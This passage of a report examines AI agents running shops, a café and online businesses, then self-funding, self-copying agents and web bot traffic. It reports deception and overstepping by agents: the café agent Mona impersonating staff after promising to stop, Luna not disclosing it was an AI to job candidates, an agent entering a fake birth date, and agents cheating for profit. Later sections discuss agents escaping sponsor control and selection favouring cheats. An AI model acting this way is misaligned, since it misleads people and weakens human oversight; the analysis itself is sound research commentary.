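The agents remained easy to mislead. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Cash enthusiastically drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Cash called it off after another employee told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, an American law of 1958, forbids such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's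 minimum.

AI agents ran a kiosk in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters were less forgiving customers than Anthropic's staff. The agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Anthropic suspects that many of its agents' mistakes came from their training to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

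### Andon Market

Claudius paid no rent, but Luna's shop, Andon Market, has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. Luna's $100,000 would cover about 13 months of rent if spent on nothing else. The shop opened on 10 April 2026, according to *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article in Spider's Web that draws on *New York Times* reporting.

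Luna found painters and contractors on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It hired two people at $22 to $24 an hour to serve customers, stock the shelves and watch for theft. It did not always tell candidates in interviews that it was an AI. When one candidate said the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it had no face.

The shop has no price labels, so customers pick up a phone and ask Luna, which compliments their choice and names a price, such as $28 for a mug. Luna keeps ordering candles. It once bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. The shop also closed for several days because of mistakes in the staff rota.

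In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the website of the shop Andon Market, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. The decisions it listed included orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. The post was a response to online critics, one of whom had asked for logs separating Luna's decisions from people's, which would be better evidence of its independence than its own account.

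People step in more often when the problem involves staff. Andon Labs handles personnel matters, so if Luna cancels a shift, people there sort out the worker's pay. They also discussed the rota with Luna after it scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend.

### The first dismissal

*The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes a worker managed by Luna who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suited to the job. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Many headlines in August 2026 made this sound more dramatic by reporting that Luna had fired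 the worker.

Petersson thought a human manager would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. People prompted the decision, checked it and acted on it, so the dismissal is poor evidence that an agent can manage staff alone. The case does show that Luna can write a sensible rule and then fail to apply it.

### Is the shop making money?

Press reports on the shop's finances conflict. At the end of April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) called it "reportedly profitable", which is almost certainly wrong. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) had appeared six days earlier, and a Ukrainian summary of it, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, gives a loss of about $13,000. The shop had then been open for less than two weeks, so much of the loss was probably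 setup costs.

Luna told a local television station that it would turn a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported, but hoped that better models would make a profit before the lease ran out. Stan found in mid-August that the shop had made sales but no profit. An SFGate reporter visited in September and judged that the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

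Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. A rough check suggests that this means $500 after paying for the goods, because rent and wages alone come to about $431 a day. The rent is about $247 a day. Andon Market's website lists 56 opening hours a week, and one employee at $23 an hour for all of them adds $184 a day. If Luna charges twice what the goods cost, the shop needs sales of about $1,000 a day, or 36 of those $28 mugs.

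### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm that an AI agent called Mona has managed since 18 April 2026. Mona ran on Google's Gemini in the first weeks. Andon Labs chose the type of business, supplied about $21,000, and told Mona to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details. Mona activates about every half hour to read messages and make decisions, so it is usually inactive when a customer walks in.

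Mona had trouble with Sweden's bureaucracy from the start. Many Swedish companies and public offices require BankID, a digital identity that only a person can hold. According to tportal's Croatian account, *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, Mona chose suppliers that did not ask for it. It signed a three-year electricity contract for that reason, without comparing prices. People had to register the business and file its tax returns. When Mona applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, it included a drawing of a street it had never seen, and they returned the application for corrections.

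Mona also used Andon Labs employees' names when writing to officials about an alcohol licence, because it reasoned that officials would take real people more seriously. When the company objected, Mona promised to stop, but soon did it again in another employee's name.

Mona's ordering was erratic. On some days the café had too much bread, and on others Mona ordered it too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When told that nobody could cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas now display Mona's stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

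Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona has no memory of placing it. This explains the napkins better than the eggs, because ordering eggs was a mistake even the first time.

By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, some of it on setup, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café was still losing money and had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

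### Steve-001

Skyfall instead bought businesses that already had customers. Its founders had started Maluuba, an AI laboratory that Microsoft acquired in 2017. In November 2026 they introduced Steve-001, a network of agents that runs three small online businesses.

Before choosing an action, Steve can test it in a program that models how customers, product use, costs and revenue affect one another. For example, it might estimate whether a cheap advertisement that attracts many visitors would sell less than a more expensive one aimed at likely buyers. It then compares the forecast with what happens and adjusts the model.

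A separate program checks each action against rules, some set by the owner and others learned by Steve over time. An action can go ahead automatically, go ahead with a notice to the owner, wait for approval, or be blocked. For example, an owner might let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and leave larger ones for a person to decide. The owner also sets the goals.

Steve can change its own harness within these limits. During a website update, two agents kept passing the job back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the necessary access. Steve then added a rule that a coordinating agent should settle such disputes.

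Skyfall AI's own figures are the only evidence of how well this works. One business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%. Another is 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it, and the third had been running on Steve for only a week. In its press release, Skyfall says the second business has "stabilized" after five years of decline, which is consistent with the 3% drop but puts it more favorably.

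The release gives the growth as "2.3x over the last quarter" and says Steve had run the first two businesses for "over two months". A quarter is three months, so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. The release also gives no revenue in dollars. If a business grew from $1,000 a month to $2,277, all of that growth might have come from a few new customers. Revenue also doesn't show whether the business spent more on advertising than the extra sales brought in.

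### Letting agents choose the business

In all these cases people chose the line of business. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test whose results Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, the agents chose it themselves. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the arrangements. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website and email. Agents could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds readily, and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

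| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money over the 77-hour test, even before counting the cost of running the models. Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, so Astra won without selling anything. An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all three models. Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

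Two businesses brought in most of Fable's revenue. One sold reports that builders need to show that a design meets energy rules, and the other printed funeral programmes on the same day. Both serve people with a definite problem and a deadline, and strangers paid for them, which is better evidence of a need than Prebid Brief could provide. But the funeral business lost $503 despite taking $338 from two sales, so it spent at least $841, much of it on advertising. All 12 sales in the test came through Google advertisements. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

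The agents differed in how much they would do alone. The rules were meant to exclude human help, but Astra asked for it 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini completed tasks that Astra and Fable passed to a person. It also twice entered a made-up date of birth on a sign-up form, which Fable refused to do.

Three days is too short to judge whether an agent can operate a business, because a new shop run by a person would probably also be losing money by then.

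### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who chose the business | Who controlled spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | A person checked each purchase | Losses in phase one, few loss-making weeks late in phase two |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs chose a shop, Luna the concept | Luna | No profit by August 2026 |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Mona | No profit by November 2026 |
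| Steve-001 | The previous owners | Steve, within the owner's rules | Revenue up in one business, slightly down in another |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | The agents | The agents | 15 losses in 77 hours |

The agents did best where people had left them the fewest decisions. Steve's better results don't show that it is a better manager than Luna, because the two ran different businesses on different models. An established online business may keep earning subscriptions for months under a mediocre manager, while a new shop has to win every customer and pay rent from the first day. Luna was also still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, by which time Anthropic had released much stronger models.

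A failure that recurs in different businesses is better evidence of how well agents run a business than any of their account balances. Claudius dropped its discount codes and brought them back, Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, and Mona reordered supplies it already had. Each agent had made a reasonable decision, or at least a harmless one, and later acted as if it hadn't. Project Vend suggests that a good harness can greatly reduce this problem, because an agent that sees the purchase price every time it sets a selling price does not need to remember it.

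None of the real businesses had a control group. To measure Luna's effect, Andon Labs would need a similar shop nearby with a human manager who had the same budget and no more retail experience than Luna. Many new shops run by people lose money in their first months. Project Vend's two phases can be compared, but Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions between them, and by the second phase its employees were also getting tired of pestering Claudius for discounts. Any of these could explain part of the improvement.

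Publicity also distorts the results. Two weeks after opening, Andon Market could advertise on its website that it had appeared on the front page of the *New York Times*, coverage that few new boutiques get. Many visitors to the Stockholm café come mainly to talk to Mona on the wall phone. The café took at least $235 a day in its first weeks. To match that in November with fewer than ten purchases, each customer would have had to spend more than $23, so trade has probably fallen as the novelty has worn off. Publicity can also hurt a business by attracting people who want to see the agent fail.

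Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market except to market Andon Labs, and admits that every article about it, including his own, helps. The founders say in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that businesses like this are coming anyway, and that they would rather run the first ones themselves and monitor them closely. The store could serve both purposes. A company that tests AI gains attention from an agent's blunders as well as its successes, and a story about 120 eggs gets more attention than one about a correct milk order. The anecdotes therefore probably make the agents look sillier than they usually are, though the losses are real.

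Skyfall has a more straightforward interest in strong early results. It is looking for five more startups to buy and run on Steve, and such results will help persuade their founders to sell. It plans to publish dashboards of each business's goals, decisions and revenue, more than Andon Labs has offered for Luna. But Skyfall will keep the businesses anonymous, so outsiders won't be able to check the figures with customers or former owners.

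## Whether an agent can pay for its own operation

Luna and Mona can lose money for months because Andon Labs keeps paying. An agent that needs a sponsor stops when the sponsor runs out of money or loses interest. An agent is *self-funding* if its expected revenue covers its own running costs. A self-funding agent that also controls its money could keep running after the people who launched it have moved on.

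Self-funding would complete the last of the five steps, which is keeping the service running. It would also remove a safeguard, because nobody would have to decide whether the service is worth the money. A sponsor who pays a monthly bill has a reason to ask that question, and can end the service by not paying.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* defines a self-sovereign agent as one that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep going, and that plans and acts through digital services without ongoing human involvement. Such an agent can also move or copy itself between computers and change its methods when conditions change. The paper considers only agents whose developers set the overall goal, such as steady revenue, and which do not rewrite it.

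The paper divides the route to this independence into four levels. A Level 1 agent, such as Luna, can use tools and work for a long time, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and money. A Level 2 agent holds its own funds and covers its costs, but it depends on one host or account, and losing that stops it however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can pay for copies of itself elsewhere, and it persists if new copies start faster than people shut down old ones. Maxwell designed StorJ to work roughly like this. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategy, tools and code, test the changes, and undo those that make things worse.

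An agent could acquire these abilities in a different order. A rich creator could pay for an agent that copies itself and rewrites its code but has never earned anything, so an agent that copies itself doesn't necessarily fund itself. The levels also measure independence rather than usefulness, so an agent could reach Level 4 without benefiting any customer.

A self-funding agent may still have an owner who collects the profits. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes three ways to divide the money when an agent makes copies. Each copy could keep everything it earns. All the copies could share a wallet with the developer, who could halt them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy could keep its own wallet and pay the developer a share of any surplus above a set amount. According to the paper, the two arrangements that pay the developer will probably appear first, because most people who build such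 agents will want a return.

### The break-even condition

An agent reaches Level 2 when, over some period such as a week,

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transactions + retries.

The agent pays for inference, which is running the language model, and for tools, which are outside services such as a search engine. It also pays for hosting (a computer and storage), payment fees on transactions, and retries when work fails and has to start again.

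Suppose an agent translates restaurant menus for $12 each. All the figures in this example are invented. Looking for work and answering messages costs $70 a week in inference, and hosting costs $20, whether or not anyone buys a menu. Each menu then adds $3, made up of $2 for inference, $0.50 for tools, $0.10 for transactions and $0.40 for retries. In a week with ten orders, the accounts look like this:

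| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inference | $90 |
| Tools | $5 |
| Hosting | $20 |
| Transactions | $1 |
| Retries | $4 |
| Total cost | $120 |
| Revenue | $120 |

The agent therefore breaks even at ten menus a week. It loses $18 with eight orders and makes $45 with fifteen. The $70 for finding work buys little use of a leading model. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so $70 pays for about 5 million input tokens and 750,000 output tokens.

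The condition has no separate term for advertising, which can matter more than everything else in it. If the menu agent paid $0.50 a click and sold to 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements, as Fable did in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, it would spend about $29 on advertising for each sale. A menu brings in $9 more than it costs to translate, so the agent would lose about $20 on every order. Even at 4%, the usual rate for businesses run by people, advertising would cost $12.50 a sale, so the agent would need most of its customers to find it some other way.

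Competition could also reduce the agent's margin. If anyone can run the same agent, someone will offer menus for $5. Matching that price would cut the margin from $9 to $2 a menu, and the agent would have to sell 45 menus a week to break even instead of ten.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* accepts that costs may exceed revenue for now, but argues that an agent could work in one profitable niche and stay idle when it has no orders. Models are also getting cheaper to run. The paper cites MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous use. These are good reasons to expect some agents to break even. But cheaper models also reduce competitors' costs, so an agent may have to pass much of the saving on to its customers.

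### How a machine pays

An agent can't open a bank account in its own name, but if it holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, it can spend the money there. StorJ was meant to use bitcoin, whose price can change by several per cent in a day, which is awkward for a program with bills in dollars. A *stablecoin* is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. Issuers typically do this by holding dollars or short-term government debt in reserve.

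The payment standard x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets a program pay in the course of an ordinary web request. Its name comes from 402, a long-neglected web status code that means "Payment Required". Suppose an agent needs a street map that costs one cent:

1. The agent requests the map.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, and the address to pay.
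3. The agent signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment, or has another company check it, and sends the map.

Nobody has to open an account or enter a card number. The method also suits very small sums, whereas the fixed fee on a typical card payment would be many times the price of the map.

With stablecoins, an agent can already buy most of what it needs to operate. *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists services that accept cryptocurrency for access to language models, and some hosting companies accept it too. The paper also points out that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level. However, the issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze the coins in a wallet, so an agent that keeps its savings in stablecoins still depends on the issuer.

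Paying with stablecoins is riskier for customers than paying by card. Someone who buys a useless translation by card can ask the card company to reverse the charge, but a stablecoin payment is normally final.

### Could an agent live on freelance work?

Freelancing seems the obvious way for an agent to earn money, since clients already pay strangers for digital work. The Remote Labor Index, described earlier, measures what share of such projects agents complete to a professional standard. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a top score of 2.5% as a reason for doubt, but that figure dates from 2025. On 10 November 2026 the top score was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the test with Scale AI, calculates that the record has doubled about every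 three months. That pace can't last long, because two more doublings would take the record past 100%.

The median project in the test originally paid $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. If clients paid that price for 41.3% of an agent's attempts and nothing for the rest, the agent would earn an average of $82.60 per attempt, so it would break even only if an attempt cost no more than that.

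The published costs aren't enough to tell whether an agent would pay for its own operation. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, covers tests from July 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and other models up to $50. These are limits, not averages, and Fable 5.2 may need less. Part of the budget pays for a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, which improves the results but adds to the cost of each attempt.

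The average of $82.60 also depends on agents succeeding equally often on cheap and expensive projects. They do best at jobs such as logos, sound effects and reports, and worst at jobs with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as architectural models. If they succeed more often on cheaper projects, they will earn less.

An agent that makes a profit on average can still go broke. For example, an agent that starts with $180 and spends $60 on each attempt will run out of money if its first three attempts fail, even if its average profit is $22.60 per attempt. The chance of this is 0.587³, or about 20%. If it started with $600, its first ten attempts would all have to fail, and the chance of that is only about 0.5%. A self-funding agent therefore needs savings as well as a profitable trade, and somebody else has to provide those savings at first.

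A freelance agent would also have to find the work. In the test, each agent receives a complete brief and all the files, and Scale Labs left out projects that involve talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not show that agents could do a whole job. The test also uses the prices that human freelancers charged. Once many agents can make an acceptable logo for a few dollars' worth of computing, few clients will pay $200 for one.

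### The Automaton

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced that he had built the first AI able to earn its existence, improve itself and copy itself without a human. He called the project the Automaton and the wider vision "Web 4.0", an internet whose users are mostly AI. In his manifesto, quoted in CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, he predicted that agents would outnumber human users "by orders of magnitude", with some acting for people and others entirely for themselves.

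According to the documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton*, once a person downloads and starts the software, it creates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain and obtains access to Conway's services. It then asks for a name, a creator's address and a "genesis prompt", the instruction it will follow from then on. After that, the agent runs in a loop. At each turn it receives its instructions, history and current balance, decides what to do, uses its tools and observes the result.

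The agent rents its computing from Conway Cloud and pays in stablecoins. It can write and run programs, put them online and register web addresses, so it could build and sell a product. The documentation doesn't specify what to sell. If the genesis prompt doesn't either, the agent has to find a need on its own, as Fable did when it came up with Prebid Brief.

The agent's balance determines how it runs. With enough money, it uses a leading model and has all its abilities. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops tasks that aren't essential. At the "critical" stage it does as little computing as possible while looking for income, and at zero it stops. This saves money, but it also makes the agent less capable when it most needs a better idea for earning some.

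A successful automaton can rent another server, put money into a new wallet and write the genesis prompt for a copy, which must then earn enough to pay for its own operation. Automatons can also change their own code while running. The software records every change, and the creator has the right to inspect them all. Letting a program that controls money rewrite its own code calls for some caution. CryptoRank reports that the lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million through an error in code that Claude Opus 4.6 had partly written.

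Every automaton also has a written constitution of three laws. The first forbids harm, including financial harm and deception, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work that people pay for voluntarily. The third forbids the agent from denying what it is or misrepresenting its actions, but allows it to withhold its reasoning and strategy from strangers.

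An automaton can't edit these laws, and it passes them on to its copies. But the licence allows anyone to modify the software, so a person could remove the laws before starting an agent. Whether an agent obeys them also depends on the model it runs on. And the laws fit poorly with the documentation, which describes an agent at the critical stage as "seeking any path to revenue".

### What has it earned?

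Most of the documentation describes what the software can do. It doesn't report how many automatons have covered their costs, how much they have earned or how long they have lasted. Without these figures, Wen's announcement shows that he built a program designed to pay for its own operation, but not that it does so.

The software doesn't need customers to keep running, either. A new wallet is empty, so the creator has to supply the first money, and the documentation includes a command for adding more, with $5 as the example. A creator who kept adding money could run an automaton for years without a sale.

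Payments on a public blockchain are visible to anyone, which makes it unusually easy, in principle, to test whether an automaton pays for its own operation. But the test requires knowing where the money came from as well as the total. Suppose an automaton receives $1,000 in a month and spends $600 on computing. If $500 came from its creator, $300 from trading in a token named after it and $200 from customers, then customers paid only a third of its costs. An investigator would have to identify the payers, since the blockchain shows addresses rather than names and a creator can use several. The investigator would also have to count the automatons that ran out of money, because looking only at the survivors would overstate how often automatons pay for themselves.

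Speculation has been a large source of money for earlier agents with wallets. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024. People then sent it tokens of a joke cryptocurrency, which it promoted, and it became rich on paper when the tokens rose enormously in price. *Self-Sovereign Agent* calls Truth Terminal a partial form of the agents it defines, but finds that most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke coins.

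The Automaton also attracted speculators. According to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, one token was supposed to pass part of its transaction fees to Wen, and his repeated indirect interactions with it encouraged traders. Such fees would go to the creator whether or not any automaton had sold anything.

The paper also gives an example of an agent with more ordinary income. Its developer reported on LinkedIn that the agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If each post took 1,500 tokens to write, the writing would cost about $120 with Claude Fable 5.2 at current prices, leaving $80 for everything else. A cheaper model would leave more. If the developer's account is accurate, the agent may well have covered its costs that week.

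Better-documented cases are less encouraging. Neither the Stockholm café nor any of the businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench* covered its costs. The leading agents in *Vending-Bench 2* covered theirs, but their customers were simulated.

In April, *Self-Sovereign Agent* said that researchers had no thorough tests measuring an agent's revenue and costs together. Andon Labs' December test partly fills this gap by reporting each business's spending and sales. A fuller test would run for months and subtract the fees for using the model.

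### Does having to earn make an agent useful?

The Automaton's documentation presents survival as a test of usefulness, on the grounds that an agent must pay for its computing and can earn money only by creating value. If this were right, self-funding would solve much of the problem of identifying needs, because only agents that met a need would last.

This is partly true. A payment is better evidence of demand than a click because the customer gives something up. An agent that has to earn money also learns quickly when it has misjudged what people want. Luna can keep ordering candles that few people want because Andon Labs covers the losses, while an agent without a sponsor would have to stop.

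But an agent can make money without creating value. Suppose one sends a million unwanted emails at a cost of $50, and 20 people pay $10 each for a worthless subscription. The agent makes a profit of $150 and passes the break-even test. If everyone else spends two seconds deleting the email, they lose about 556 hours in total, which the agent's accounts don't include. The 2,000 blog posts might be a milder example, because they earned money through a publishing platform, but that doesn't show that readers learned anything from them.

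Speculation also breaks the link between payment and need. People who buy a joke coin usually hope to resell it at a higher price. The agent that issued the coin can pay for years of computing with the proceeds, even if most buyers lose money.

Some useful services would also fail the test. An agent that helped homeless people find a bed for the night might do a lot of good but never earn any money from them. It would need a charity or a city to pay for it, so it would again depend on a sponsor.

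*Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent trying to maximise revenue may discover that illegal or barely legal work pays better, even if its developer did not intend it to do such work. Unlike ordinary malicious software, it could keep refining a fraud based on what worked. According to the paper, training in legal and ethical limits should reduce this risk but not remove it. The vending simulations support both parts of this prediction, since some agents cheated for profit but the one that earned the most never lied.

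Even if most agents are honest at launch, most of the survivors may be cheats. Suppose people launch 1,000 self-funding agents, of which 900 are honest and 100 cheat. If 5% of the honest agents and half of the cheats cover their costs, 45 honest agents and 50 cheats remain, so the share of cheats rises from a tenth to more than half. If the survivors pay for copies of themselves, the next generation starts with that mixture. Maxwell relied on the same kind of selection to improve StorJ. Such selection favours whatever brings in money, so it improves the service only where cheating is unprofitable.

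According to an article on MEXC, the dispute over Web 4.0 is about whether making survival a goal, perhaps even ahead of completing the task, will distort what an agent does. The Automaton's constitution is meant to prevent this by ranking honesty above survival. But the software adjusts the agent's abilities according to its balance, and has no comparable measure of whether customers benefited.

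### Buterin's objection

Two days after Wen's announcement, Vitalik Buterin replied, "Bro, this is wrong." His criticism carried some weight because he had helped popularise autonomous agents more than a decade earlier and had co-founded the blockchain that holds automatons' wallets.

His main complaint was that Wen was lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains this distance as the length of the loop between human values and an AI's decisions. The loop is short with an ordinary assistant because the user sees a bad answer and corrects it. An automaton's creator writes one prompt, but the agent may then act for months, and its copies follow prompts that no person wrote.

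ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces a post in which Buterin wrote that this was already producing "slop instead of solving useful problems for people". He feared that with much more powerful AI it would increase the risk of irreversible harm to humanity. He accepted that AI would advance exponentially whatever anyone did, and concluded that people should work on choosing its direction rather than speeding it up. A year earlier he had described the kind he preferred as "mecha suits for the human mind", meaning AI that makes people more capable.

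He also said automatons were not sovereign, because they run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, Wen was encouraging people to ignore the dependence on large companies that Ethereum's supporters had set out to reduce. Conway Research confirms much of this in its documentation, which lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 among the available models. Wen himself was buying the servers for Conway Cloud. An automaton with plenty of money would still stop if Conway closed and nobody else would host it, so even one that earns enough to reach Level 2 of the four-level scale has not clearly got past it.

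Wen justifies the project in its documentation by arguing that people have built AI systems that can think for themselves but won't let them act for themselves, so even the most intelligent one can't buy a $5 server. His design includes some feedback from people, since creators can inspect every change to the code and customers can refuse to pay. According to MEXC, supporters argued that the experiment deserved encouragement even if it was immature.

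These forms of feedback are real but weak. A right to inspect the code does little good if the creator has lost interest, which is when self-funding matters most. Customers who stop paying may eventually put an agent out of business, but the people who receive its spam have no payments to withhold.

Addressing one of Buterin's two complaints would also worsen the other. Automatons depend on OpenAI, Anthropic and Conway, so "sovereign" is the wrong word for them, but that dependence also gives people several ways to stop one that does harm. An automaton that needed none of those companies would be more sovereign, but its feedback distance would be longer.

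## How many agents are on the web and how they interact

Even if no single agent can manage all five steps, many agents might manage them together, with one noticing a need, another building something to meet it and a third keeping it running. A *bot* is any program that automatically requests material from websites, and few bots are agents. Headlines about bots in 2026 still gave the impression that the web already had enough agents to divide the work this way. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that bots overtook people in June by one measure from Cloudflare, an internet company whose network handles more than 20% of the web.

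### Measuring bot traffic

Cloudflare's data produce two very different estimates of the bot share of traffic, depending on which requests are counted. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the bot share of requests for web pages, while *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) uses Cloudflare's count of all requests. The security companies DataDome and Imperva count bots on the sites they protect, and their figures appear in *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Help Net Security, 2026) and *Bad Bot Report 2026* (Imperva, 2026).

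| Source of data | What it counts | Period | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | All web requests | July to September 2026 | 35.5% |
| DataDome | Requests to more than 75,000 customer sites | July 2025 to June 2026 | 26.5% |
| Imperva | Traffic to sites and applications it protects | 2025 | Over 53% |

Cloudflare's higher figure counts only requests for HTML pages, which excludes apps, video and other content, as VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* explains. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests its pictures, fonts and scripts, but a bot that only wants the text can skip them. In June, bots made 57.5% of page requests and 34.8% of all requests. If every request belonged to a page visit, a person's visit would have to generate about two and a half times as many requests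 as a bot's to produce both figures.

Imperva's figure is high partly because the company protects login pages, checkouts and similar targets, where bots concentrate. The best estimate for the whole web is probably 35.5%, since it covers every kind of request on a large and varied network.

Even that figure depends on software that estimates which visitors are bots. On 24 September the share jumped by about two percentage points, and rose the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects Cloudflare changed how it classifies traffic. Bots can also pass for people. When DataDome sent ten kinds of simulated bot to popular websites, 65.3% of the sites detected none of them.

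### What the bots are doing

Bots visit websites for at least five different reasons:

- Crawlers copy pages in bulk, to build a search engine's index or to train a language model.
- Scrapers extract particular facts, such as a rival shop's prices.
- Attack bots try out stolen passwords and cards, or flood a site with requests.
- Some agents fetch pages because a user has just asked a question or set a task.
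- Other agents visit sites on their own schedule, in pursuit of a mandate.

Companies define these groups differently. DataDome treats scraping as an attack, and it makes up 70.9% of what the company calls bad bot traffic. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) uses "scraper" for programs that supply AI products with fresh information, including pages an assistant looks up to answer a user's question. DataDome can therefore count a lookup of this kind as an attack.

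Most AI traffic comes from programs that only read. In December 2025, according to HUMAN Security, training crawlers made up 74% of it and scrapers 24%. Agents that click on links, fill in forms and buy things made up 1.7%. Their traffic had grown by 7,851% in a year, but from almost nothing. Their share has probably risen since then.

Cloudflare's *Shared Dictionaries* (2026) gives a larger figure, attributing just under 10% of all requests in March 2026 to "agentic actors". According to a footnote, bots made 31.3% of requests and AI accounted for 29% to 30% of bot traffic, so AI bots made about 9% of all requests. The figure is misleading because "agentic actors" therefore seems to cover every AI bot, including training crawlers.

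Page fetches on behalf of users are also hard to count. TechnologyChecker put them at 3.66% of AI crawling from July to September 2026. But in September, the program that fetches pages for Claude's users made 5.72% of requests from all the bots whose identity Cloudflare had verified, which suggests that TechnologyChecker's figure misses some fetches. Even 5.72% of bot requests would be only about 2% of all web requests.

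Page fetches by agents can raise the bot share of web traffic even if people want the same things as before. Sandi Besen, an IBM researcher quoted in IBM's *The web’s top user?*, says one question to a research agent may trigger about 20 searches. If someone used to open three pages to compare kettles and now asks an agent, websites lose three visits from a person and gain perhaps 20 from a bot.

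None of these sources gives a separate figure for agents that work on their own schedule. HUMAN Security found that 2.3% of agents' page visits in 2025 were to checkout pages, and it treats this as evidence that agents make purchases without direct human involvement. But a visit to a checkout page doesn't show whether a user had asked for the purchase.

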